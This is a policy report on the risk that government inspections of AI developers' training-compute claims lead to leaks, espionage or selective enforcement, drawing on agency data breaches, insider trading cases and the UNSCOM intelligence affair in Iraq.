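# Risks that government compute inspections serve espionage, leaks or political ends

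## What compute inspections are and what inspectors can see

In a compute inspection, a public body checks a compute claim, which is an AI developer's statement of how much computing power it used, where, and for what. The inspecting body may read documents, compare logs, take remote measurements or visit a data centre. Several governments now have rules that depend on such claims, and they mostly take the developer's word. Developers fear that inspectors could leak trade secrets, pass findings to other agencies, or target firms that the government dislikes. Few compute inspections have taken place anywhere, so much of the evidence on these fears comes from older kinds of inspection in arms control, tax, chemicals and finance, some of which are more comparable than others.

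### Training compute as a legal threshold

During training, chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers inside a model (its weights, or parameters) until the model does well at its task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a practical reason for counting FLOP. The count rises with both the size of the model and the number of training examples, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two. A model with a billion parameters typically takes about 10²³ FLOP to train, and above that level the Commission will usually treat a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, as "general-purpose".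 Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times more, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet a cybersecurity standard.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains why lawmakers like this measure. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Using large amounts of compute is expensive, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them. Outsiders can also, in principle, check the figure without seeing how the model works, which suggests that compute inspections could be among the less intrusive kinds.

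The Commission itself calls this measure an "imperfect proxy". Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations. Some recent models also get much of their ability from work done after the main training run, or from longer reasoning when a user asks a question. Erben and colleagues thought a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was already too low in 2025 and recommended 10²⁶, so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models.

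### Why a declared figure might need checking

A developer just above the threshold has a reason to report a number just below it. It could also leave a training run out of its reports. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical company with its own data centre that reports using 80% of its compute for inference (running finished models for users) and 20% for training, when the whole site is being used for one large training run. Ordinary accounting might not catch this, since the chips and the electricity bill are the same either way.

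Operators can also declare inaccurate compute figures without lying. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run that its operator might declare as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. EU rules allow for some error. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. A gap of a third or a half therefore doesn't necessarily mean the operator lied, and someone has to decide how to interpret it.

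There are two standard ways to estimate the total compute used to train a model. The hardware method multiplies the chips' top speed by the hours they ran and by the share of that speed they reached in practice. The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them, perhaps adding a third based on energy use. They would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, though the two methods can differ by a factor of two with nobody at fault. A more serious weakness is that every input comes from the developer, so a consistent set of false numbers would pass.

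A stricter approach is compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes for treaties. The inspector estimates the total work a set of chips did, then checks whether the declared uses account for nearly all of it. Any large remainder could be an undeclared training run. But the inspector has to know something about each job to accept its declared use, and so begins to see the company's research as well as its compute totals.

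A tamper-proof meter on every chip would make compute much easier to verify, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found none ready for use. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on self-reported compute, and that none had an independent technical way to verify it.

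### From a yes-or-no answer to the weights

An inspector can ask for very little or for almost everything. The table lists kinds of evidence from least to most revealing, with a judgment of what each would be worth to a competitor.

| Evidence | What it tells an inspector | Worth to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer about a threshold | Whether extra duties apply | Close to nothing, unless the model is still secret |
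| Total training compute | How far the model sits from the line | A rough guide to budget and ambition |
| Chip counts and chip-hours | Whether the hardware could have produced the total | Capacity, costs and efficiency |
| Power and network records | When large runs began and ended, and how many chips worked together | Hints of release dates and cluster design |
| Job logs | What each group of chips was doing | A map of the research programme, dead ends included |
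| Code and training settings | How the developer trained the model | The recipe, without the years of trial and error |
| Model weights | The model itself | The finished product, ready to run |

Cloud companies already hold much of the evidence in the upper rows. They record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and maintenance, and Ansari rates this data as usable now. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguishes usage figures, such as processing power and training time, from the content that customers store and process, which is often under encryption that the cloud company cannot undo. This distinction also matters for American search law. A developer that owns its data centres has no such intermediary, so an inspector would have to get even the basic figures from the developer.

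Less revealing evidence also tends to prove less. A data centre's electricity use can show that something large is running, but climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that sorts computing jobs by their power and network patterns has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the jobs. If the inspector suspects deliberate deceit, there will be pressure to seek the more revealing evidence further down the table. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar progression, from measuring the amount of computation, to telling one type of job from another, to verifying details of the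 model and its training data.

Timing affects the value of the evidence as much as type does. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify the regulator once they have committed resources to a run, up to about two weeks before it begins. They suggest that developers could then hand over details such as the cluster's specifications, the model's architecture, the training recipe, the size of the dataset and the expected completion date. They add that the paperwork should be proportionate to the need. Still, such a filing would contain a fair part of the information in the "code and training settings" row months before the product came out, when it would be most valuable to a rival.

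An inspector checking whether a model's training passed 10²⁵ FLOP has little use for its weights, since the model's size is enough for the calculation. Weights become relevant because some of the same officials also test what models can do.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act requires developers to keep records that a compute inspection would start from. Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. A developer whose model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations must also notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks.

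Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. This power seems to cover chip-hours and job logs when they are relevant to a compute claim. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments.

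According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through APIs (the interfaces by which other software uses a model) or to source code. An evaluation can test compliance with the duty to notify, so a doubtful compute claim could in principle lead to one.

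In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how far that access goes. A request can cover model weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the level of access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so far as this protects the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is sensible because a developer that watches a test can prepare for the next one, but it also leaves the developer without its own record of what the evaluators looked at, which would be one of the first things it wanted after a leak.

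The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has said it will first rely on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use formal requests and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover if those dialogues are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

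The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it clarifies the AI Office's powers of remote and on-site inspection. The new article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 75a*, lets officials enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Officials have these powers when they supervise certain AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot, rather than the models underneath. The European Commission's *Article 75* page limits these mainly to systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and to systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

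The EU can demand documents about a model's training compute and get deep access to the model, but it has no express power to enter a data centre to check the compute claim for the model itself. The new power of entry also applies only within the EU, and Erben and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. In practice, the legal separation between a chatbot and its model may be less clear, because the companies subject to this power usually keep the records of both in the same offices.

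### What the US can demand

The United States began building a compute-reporting system, then dropped it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold and companies to report the existence and location of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A draft rule of January 2024 would have had cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, along with the customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Lu points out that the draft would have covered models based on their potential capabilities, without explaining how a cloud company could determine them. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

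His own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, does not mention training compute. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations and to set a level above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order calls for appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It also rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, and it creates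 no rights that a developer could enforce in court against the government.

That last clause is standard in executive orders, but it means that a developer whose secrets got out would have to seek a remedy under another law or an agreement with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could become a target for attackers, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and safety testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The terms that developers have accepted are hard to judge, because the official who confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete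 gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

California has gone further than any other state with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Under the law, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get some power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. SB 53 does not set up inspections of data centres or compute records.

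As of December 2026, no US agency has a power designed for inspecting compute. Subpoenas and search warrants are available, as they are for any business, but they weren't designed for checking claims about compute. Britain has no such power either. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them.

### Three different harms

People who object to compute inspections often speak of "misuse", and the word covers at least three things that need different remedies.

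Disclosure to outsiders means that a rival firm, a foreign government or the public gets hold of what the inspectors learned. It may involve a spy or a bribe, but it can also happen by accident, through a file sent to the wrong address, a weak password or an expert who takes what they remember to a new job. The damage depends heavily on the evidence's place in the table above, since job logs can do harm that a yes-or-no answer cannot.

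In onward use, the information stays inside the state, but another agency gets it or officials use it for a new purpose. An intelligence service might want to know where a company keeps its largest clusters, and a trade ministry might want chip counts when it decides on export licences. Some of this would be lawful, and officials might think it sensible. Even a modest total can interest them. The American framework complicates the problem further because an intelligence agency takes part from the start, so there may be no later transfer for a rule to block.

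Selective use means that officials turn the inspection itself against a particular firm by choosing whom to inspect, when, how often and how harshly to interpret the results. This can harm the firm even if no secret leaks, because news of an investigation can be enough to delay a product or unsettle customers. Officials have room to do this because compute estimates are imprecise. Suppose two developers each declare 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the hardware records at both indicate 1.2 × 10²⁵. An official could accept one firm's explanation about repeated calculations and open proceedings against the other, and could defend either decision on the numbers alone.

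## How trade secrets escape from government hands

Agencies have lost confidential business information to hackers, to their own officials and through mistakes. Most of the well-documented cases involve financial or personal records, and few involve the kind of technical designs an AI developer would most want to protect. These cases are better evidence of how agencies lose information than of what a rival could do with it.

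### Hackers

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, disclosed that intruders had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people. Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report* states that 19.7 million of them were applicants, and that a congressional committee found basic controls could have prevented the theft. The committee's investigators traced the intrusion back to 2012. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), OPM logged activity on its network so poorly that nobody will ever know for certain everything the intruders took. A breach involving an EU model evaluation could leave the same uncertainty if the developer had to switch off its own logging and the Commission did not keep good logs itself.

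Thieves profited from regulatory data much faster in the hack of EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker got into EDGAR in 2016 and copied test files, which companies could send in advance to check that the system would accept their real filings. Some of these files contained genuine, unpublished earnings. Traders who received the files dealt ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million.

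SEC staff detected a breach that October but saw no evidence that anyone had taken data, Fortune (2017) reported. They looked again only after the enforcement division noticed suspicious trading. A theft of training methods might not produce a similar warning, because the thief would use them to improve a model rather than to trade. The SEC also had real earnings in a test file, where it didn't need them.

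The closest precedent for a leak from a compute inspection is the email breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines large US banks. The OCC (2025) said the hacked emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that it used in its examinations. The hackers had access to roughly 150,000 emails, going back to May 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that they got into the mailboxes of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, and SecurityWeek, citing Bloomberg, put the number of accounts at 103. Supervisors discuss their work in ordinary email, so a developer's chip counts or release dates could escape the same way even if the inspecting body kept the original files on a secure system.

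According to Sagalow (2025), Microsoft alerted the OCC to the intrusion in February 2025, but many banks did not know about it until press reports appeared in April. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon then reportedly paused some electronic information sharing with the agency.

A 2026 breach of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a non-profit through which US state regulators pool insurance data, did less damage, partly because the hackers missed some of the confidential data. Sellers, in *Terabytes of data dumped on the dark web*, reports that a group called ShinyHunters published 3.1 terabytes and claimed to have more than 264,000 filings from insurers and about 45,000 files from credit rating agencies. According to the NAIC (2026), the insurers' filings were already public, but some of the ratings were confidential. The hackers didn't get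 the reports that explain those ratings, or insurers' confidential capital data. An inspecting body could likewise store compute totals separately from the job logs behind them.

*NAIC criticized over network flaws and communication after cyberattack* (Hilton, 2026) quotes a letter in which an insurance trade group faults the NAIC for not separating its sensitive systems from one another and for taking nearly a week to announce the breach.

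Attacks on US agencies have continued. *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a breach of a Homeland Security network that private firms also use to share sensitive information. In November, *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reported attacks on systems at the Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

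### Officials, present and former

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had legitimate access to the agency's system for tracking new drug applications. From about July 2006 to March 2011, he bought drug companies' shares when he saw good news coming and bet against them when he saw bad news, using the accounts of relatives and acquaintances. The Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012) puts his profits and avoided losses at more than $3.7 million. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

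The FDA's tracking system had a password, and Liang had to declare his investments every year. Neither safeguard stopped him, because he was authorised to use the system and he lied on the form. In 2009 alone he left out about $1.04 million in trading income.

Liang traded shares on what he knew and did not give a formula to a rival drug company. An official with access to compute filings could do the same. He would know things that move share prices, such as that a large training run had failed or that a release was two months away, and could trade shares in a listed developer, such as Google's parent company, Alphabet, or in a chip supplier.

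There is less evidence on officials who take secrets to a competitor. The nearest case, reported in Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye*, involves a former deputy director of the FDA's generic drugs office who had moved to an industry association. The SEC said he tricked a former colleague into sharing information about a generic version of the blood thinner Lovenox, on behalf of a hedge fund he was secretly working for. He relied more on his contacts than on what he remembered, and the information went to an investor rather than a manufacturer.

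AI could produce more cases like this, because regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 report on California's AI law, list one writer who has since joined the state office that receives developers' incident reports, another who has joined Anthropic, and an adviser now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them did anything wrong. But an inspector who has read three developers' training recipes can't forget them after joining a fourth, and a court would struggle to separate what the inspector remembered from what they worked out themselves.

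### Mistakes and records requests

In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mistakenly released the secret formula of Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, in response to a records request, the Washington Post reported at the time. This is one of the few known cases of an agency releasing a real technical secret.

A more recent mistake involved the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps other agencies and companies defend their networks. In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that an agency contractor had put the keys to several highly privileged cloud accounts in a public folder on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with files on how the agency builds and tests its software. The secrets were the agency's own, not a company's, but the leak shows that even a technically skilled agency can expose secrets through carelessness. An AI inspecting body would probably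 rely on contractors too.

### Why a shared store is a richer target

An inspecting body that supervises several developers holds information from each of them. Thomas, Janik and colleagues (2026) write in *The NAIC Data Breach* that collecting data in a single store makes regulators more efficient but also gives attackers a single valuable target. Sellers likewise argues that one breach of a regulator affects every company that files with it.

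Whether the inspecting body is a richer target than a single developer depends on what it keeps. Suppose a complete break-in at any one developer would be worth 100 to a spy, in arbitrary units, and the inspecting body holds files worth 30 from each of five developers. Breaking into the inspecting body would then be worth 150, more than breaking into any one developer. If it held only a yes-or-no answer worth 1 from each, breaking in would be worth 5, and the spy would do better to target a developer.

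These sums leave out the value of comparing developers' records. Someone with job logs from five developers in a common format could see which methods several of them had tried and abandoned, and which developer was furthest ahead. No single developer's files could reveal this. Pooling also means that even a developer that spends heavily on security gets only the inspecting body's level of protection for the copies it hands over.

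### What US law forbids

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), the main federal law against leaks by officials, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information without legal authority. The Act expressly covers information from an examination or investigation, so it would apply to the findings of a compute inspection. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of their job.

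Prosecutors rarely use the Trade Secrets Act. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a Syracuse University project that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* counted about 124 under the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets, though that total covers many years and all kinds of defendants. The low number for the Trade Secrets Act could mean that officials seldom leak, that they aren't caught, or that prosecutors prefer heavier charges, such as the securities fraud and false statements to which Liang pleaded guilty.

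The Act also has gaps. According to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the employee knew the disclosure was forbidden, which excludes most accidental disclosures. The same section discourages prosecutors from using the Act when an official released information in a good-faith attempt to answer a records request. The Act covers federal employees and a few specified groups but doesn't mention ordinary contractors, and it applies poorly to people who have already left government. It doesn't cover state officials or hackers at all.

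A company can't sue under the Act either, the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The Court did let companies ask for judicial review of an agency's decision to release their information, but this helps only if they learn of the release in time.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor, request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4, reproduced in a *Statutory Appendix* filed with the Supreme Court, lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from someone else. For decades, many courts treated information as confidential only if there was proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

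The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked for the amount of food-stamp spending at individual shops. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether such an assurance is always necessary, so an inspecting body should give one in writing to be safe. A developer's job logs should easily qualify as confidential, but a compute total might not if the developer has already published it. US law protects secrets better against records requests than against any other way they leave an agency, provided the official handling the request recognises the secret.

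California's SB 53 goes further by exempting developers' reports of serious safety incidents, and their summaries of the risks from models they use internally, from the state's public records law. Developers may also black out trade secrets in the safety documents that the law requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state office that receives the reports can still share them with other parts of government if it weighs the risk to trade secrets, and these rules don't protect the office's computers from hacking.

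### What compensation can repair

A company whose secrets the government has given away may be able to claim payment under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let the EPA use its test data when considering rivals' applications and disclose some of the data to the public. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but it recognised a possible taking only for data that Monsanto had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Before that period there was no such promise, and after it Monsanto knew the new terms when it submitted data to get permission to sell its products.

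So a developer's claim would depend heavily on what the government had promised when it collected the information. If a future law explicitly allowed inspectors to publish compute totals, a developer that filed one afterwards would have a weak claim. The ruling also allowed Monsanto to seek compensation after a disclosure, but not to block it beforehand.

Theft by hackers fits this doctrine poorly, because a taking normally results from something the government intended or could predict. People whose records were stolen in the OPM hack won a $63 million settlement, but they relied on the Privacy Act, which protects individuals and not companies. A developer has better options against the thief. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets victims sue and, in some circumstances, get a court to order the seizure of stolen material before trial (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A seizure order might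 recover a laptop in California, but it would not reach a copy on a server in a country that ignores US courts.

Even a generous award would repair little after the loss of model weights. Whoever has the weights can copy them without limit, run the model immediately and train away its safeguards. Any resulting harm may fall on people who get no share of the award. A leaked training method is harder to use. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, points out that stolen designs for a complex machine are of limited help without the experience of the engineers who run it. But a competitor that understands the method can't unlearn it, and the method's main value to the developer was a head start. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. If a court took three years to reach a verdict, the lead it was valuing would have disappeared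 long before.

Compensation works better when the leaked evidence is less revealing. A competitor that learns how many chip-hours a model used gains a limited advantage, which shrinks once the model is on sale. The weights are at risk mainly when officials also test the model.

### How much risk inspections add

Developers also lose secrets in ways that don't involve government. In 2020 a court convicted Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, of stealing Google's self-driving car secrets, and Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) describes a later indictment of former Google engineers for allegedly stealing secrets to benefit Iran. Advisers can lose secrets too. Bloomberg Government's *Jones Day Law Firm Says Hackers Accessed Some Clients’ Data* (2026) reports that hackers reached the files of ten of the law firm's clients. Lohn cites the 2026 leak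 of Anthropic's own code. He also notes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training copies on their models' answers, which requires no break-in. He thinks American AI companies are often relative newcomers with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage.

The important figure is therefore how much an inspection adds to the existing risk. Suppose a developer and its suppliers have a 10% chance of losing a particular secret in a given year, and an inspecting body with a copy has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05), or 14.5%, so the inspection adds 4.5 percentage points. For a very careful developer whose own risk is 1%, the total rises to just under 6%, almost six times what it was. The best-protected developers therefore have the strongest grounds for complaint,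 because an inspection increases their risk by the largest proportion. These percentages are invented, and there seem to be no good public estimates of the real ones.

The risks aren't fully independent either. The software flaw behind the NAIC breach let hackers into more than 100 organisations, according to Sellers. If the same flaw exposes both the developer and the inspecting body, the second copy adds less risk. If the inspecting body holds only a compute total, its 5% risk applies only to that total, not to the weights or the training recipe.

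Developers also have less choice about inspectors than about other partners, such as law firms, which they can drop after a breach. When the NAIC lost the confidential ratings, some rating agencies stopped sending it data, and it gave them assurances from outside experts to try to win them back. All the feeds had resumed by 10 August 2026, about two months after the NAIC discovered the breach. But a developer that refused a formal EU request for information because of a similar breach would risk a fine.

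## Inspections as a channel for intelligence agencies

Most of the leaks described so far happened against the agency's wishes. A government can also deliberately use an inspection to gather intelligence, sometimes without telling the inspectors. The best-documented case involves UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998.

### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment

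After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM dealt with the chemical, biological and missile programmes and helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the nuclear one. Jacobs (1999), a former UNSCOM chief inspector, writes in *UNSCOM* that no arms control body had tried to disarm a country against its will before. Amorim (1999) told the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* that the inspectors had a right to enter any site at any time, read any document and question anyone.

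UNSCOM had these powers but no intelligence section of its own. TIME reported in January 1999 that UNSCOM had asked UN members for help in 1992, and that the United States lent a U-2 spy plane with its crew and supplied satellite photographs. UNSCOM's chairman said at least 40 other countries contributed. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

In FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), the American inspector Scott Ritter said that people who can read U-2 photographs work for governments, mostly in intelligence. David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, doubted that he would have found anything without satellite photographs and similar help. But he called accepting intelligence agencies' help "a bargain with the devil", because the agencies would eventually use their access for their own work.

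### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, General Hussein Kamel, defected and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that moved them also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would also learn about Saddam's security.

Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer, asked Israel to lend UNSCOM radio scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then chaired UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post story of 8 January 1999 in which American and UN officials described the operation. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. The inspectors got the results too late to catch weapons on the move, but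 learned from them how Iraq hid its weapons.

The United States took over the operation in March 1998. American officials said this was because UNSCOM's leaders feared for their inspectors' lives if Iraqis found the scanners, while Ritter said Washington wanted sole control of the intelligence. According to TIME, American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic receivers, which relayed the signals they picked up to NSA headquarters by satellite.

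Washington then shared only what it considered relevant, and only with UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israel had given the inspectors complete transcripts, but the NSA gave them partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them examine the raw material at NSA headquarters.

UNSCOM's leaders had agreed to the eavesdropping, and Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that it might reveal information useful for tracking Saddam. In 1998 they lost the ability to see what their own operation collected. An inspecting body without experts in AI training could end up in the same position if it sent a developer's job logs to an intelligence agency for analysis. It would get back a summary it couldn't check, and the agency would have the logs.

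### The antennas in the camera system

UNSCOM also had more than a hundred video cameras at Iraqi sites that could make either civilian goods or weapons. At first its staff had to drive out to change the tapes and batteries. The United States offered to build a radio relay to send the pictures to Baghdad, and American technicians installed it in 1996.

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that these technicians were intelligence operatives, and that antennas they had hidden in the relay picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that, unlike in the scanner operation, UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, and the information they were meant to collect had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post also said that at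 least two other technicians lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

The evidence for the antennas is good but unofficial. The Post cited government employees and classified documents, while the White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about such an operation. Ekeus told FRONTLINE that ordering it was "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said it would have been wrong if it happened.

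The relay did the job that UNSCOM wanted it for, so the inspectors had no obvious reason to take it apart.

### What officials confirmed and what Ritter alleged

American officials confirmed the scanner operation in January 1999. Until then they had denied using any intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes. The same month, officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams (Solomon, *War and Forgetfulness a Bloody Media Game*).

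Ritter went much further after he resigned in August 1998. He said the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992. He also said that an inspection team with nine CIA officials on it was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. The New York Times reported that he didn't provide proof of all his claims, according to CBS News.

His most serious allegation was that American planners used his team's findings to choose targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. He argued that the bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of a commander and of Saddam's bodyguards, in a barracks nobody had known about before his inspectors found it. Butler strongly doubted the allegation because the United States had many other sources. A White House spokesman denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served any effort to overthrow Saddam.

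The officials who spoke to TIME partly supported Ritter. They conceded that the NSA had recorded details that could help track Saddam's guards and identify possible bombing targets, though they described the help as modest. Their account makes the targeting claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Ritter had reasons for resentment, since Washington had cut off his access to the intercepts and the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel.

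### The American defence and the end of inspections

American officials argued that UN resolutions had explicitly called for intelligence support. They also blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president. "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq," a White House aide told TIME. These arguments are a reasonable defence of the scanners, which UNSCOM had approved and which helped its search, but they don't justify the antennas if the Post's report was right.

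The inspectors left Iraq before the main newspaper reports appeared, so the scandal did not drive them out. Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the remaining staff left on 16 December, the day the bombing began. Kay blamed Iraq's behaviour for undermining UNSCOM, and thought Ritter's decision to speak publicly had effectively ended it.

The reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back to Iraq. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said they might have fatally undermined its credibility, and Russia called for it to be abolished. For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying while it hid weapons programmes from them. It had an obvious motive to make the accusation, but the accusation was partly true.

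On 27 March 1999, a UN panel reported on how to restart inspections. Although 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, it recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. It also wanted inspections to serve only the Security Council's resolutions. The Acronym Institute quotes the panel's advice that relations with intelligence providers "should be one-way only".

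The Security Council largely followed this advice when it created UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. UNMOVIC recruited its own inspectors, and intelligence agencies could give it information but could not expect any in return. The rule preserved the kind of help Kay had valued, but an agency that gets nothing back has less reason to share its best leads.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

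Iran made a similar charge against the IAEA in June 2025. Iranian media published documents that Iran said its intelligence service had taken from Israel. The outlets alleged that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had coordinated with Israeli officials, and that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who later died in attacks.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July. Grossi defended the agency's impartiality and rejected the charge that its reporting had helped bring about the attack. He pointed out that its inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

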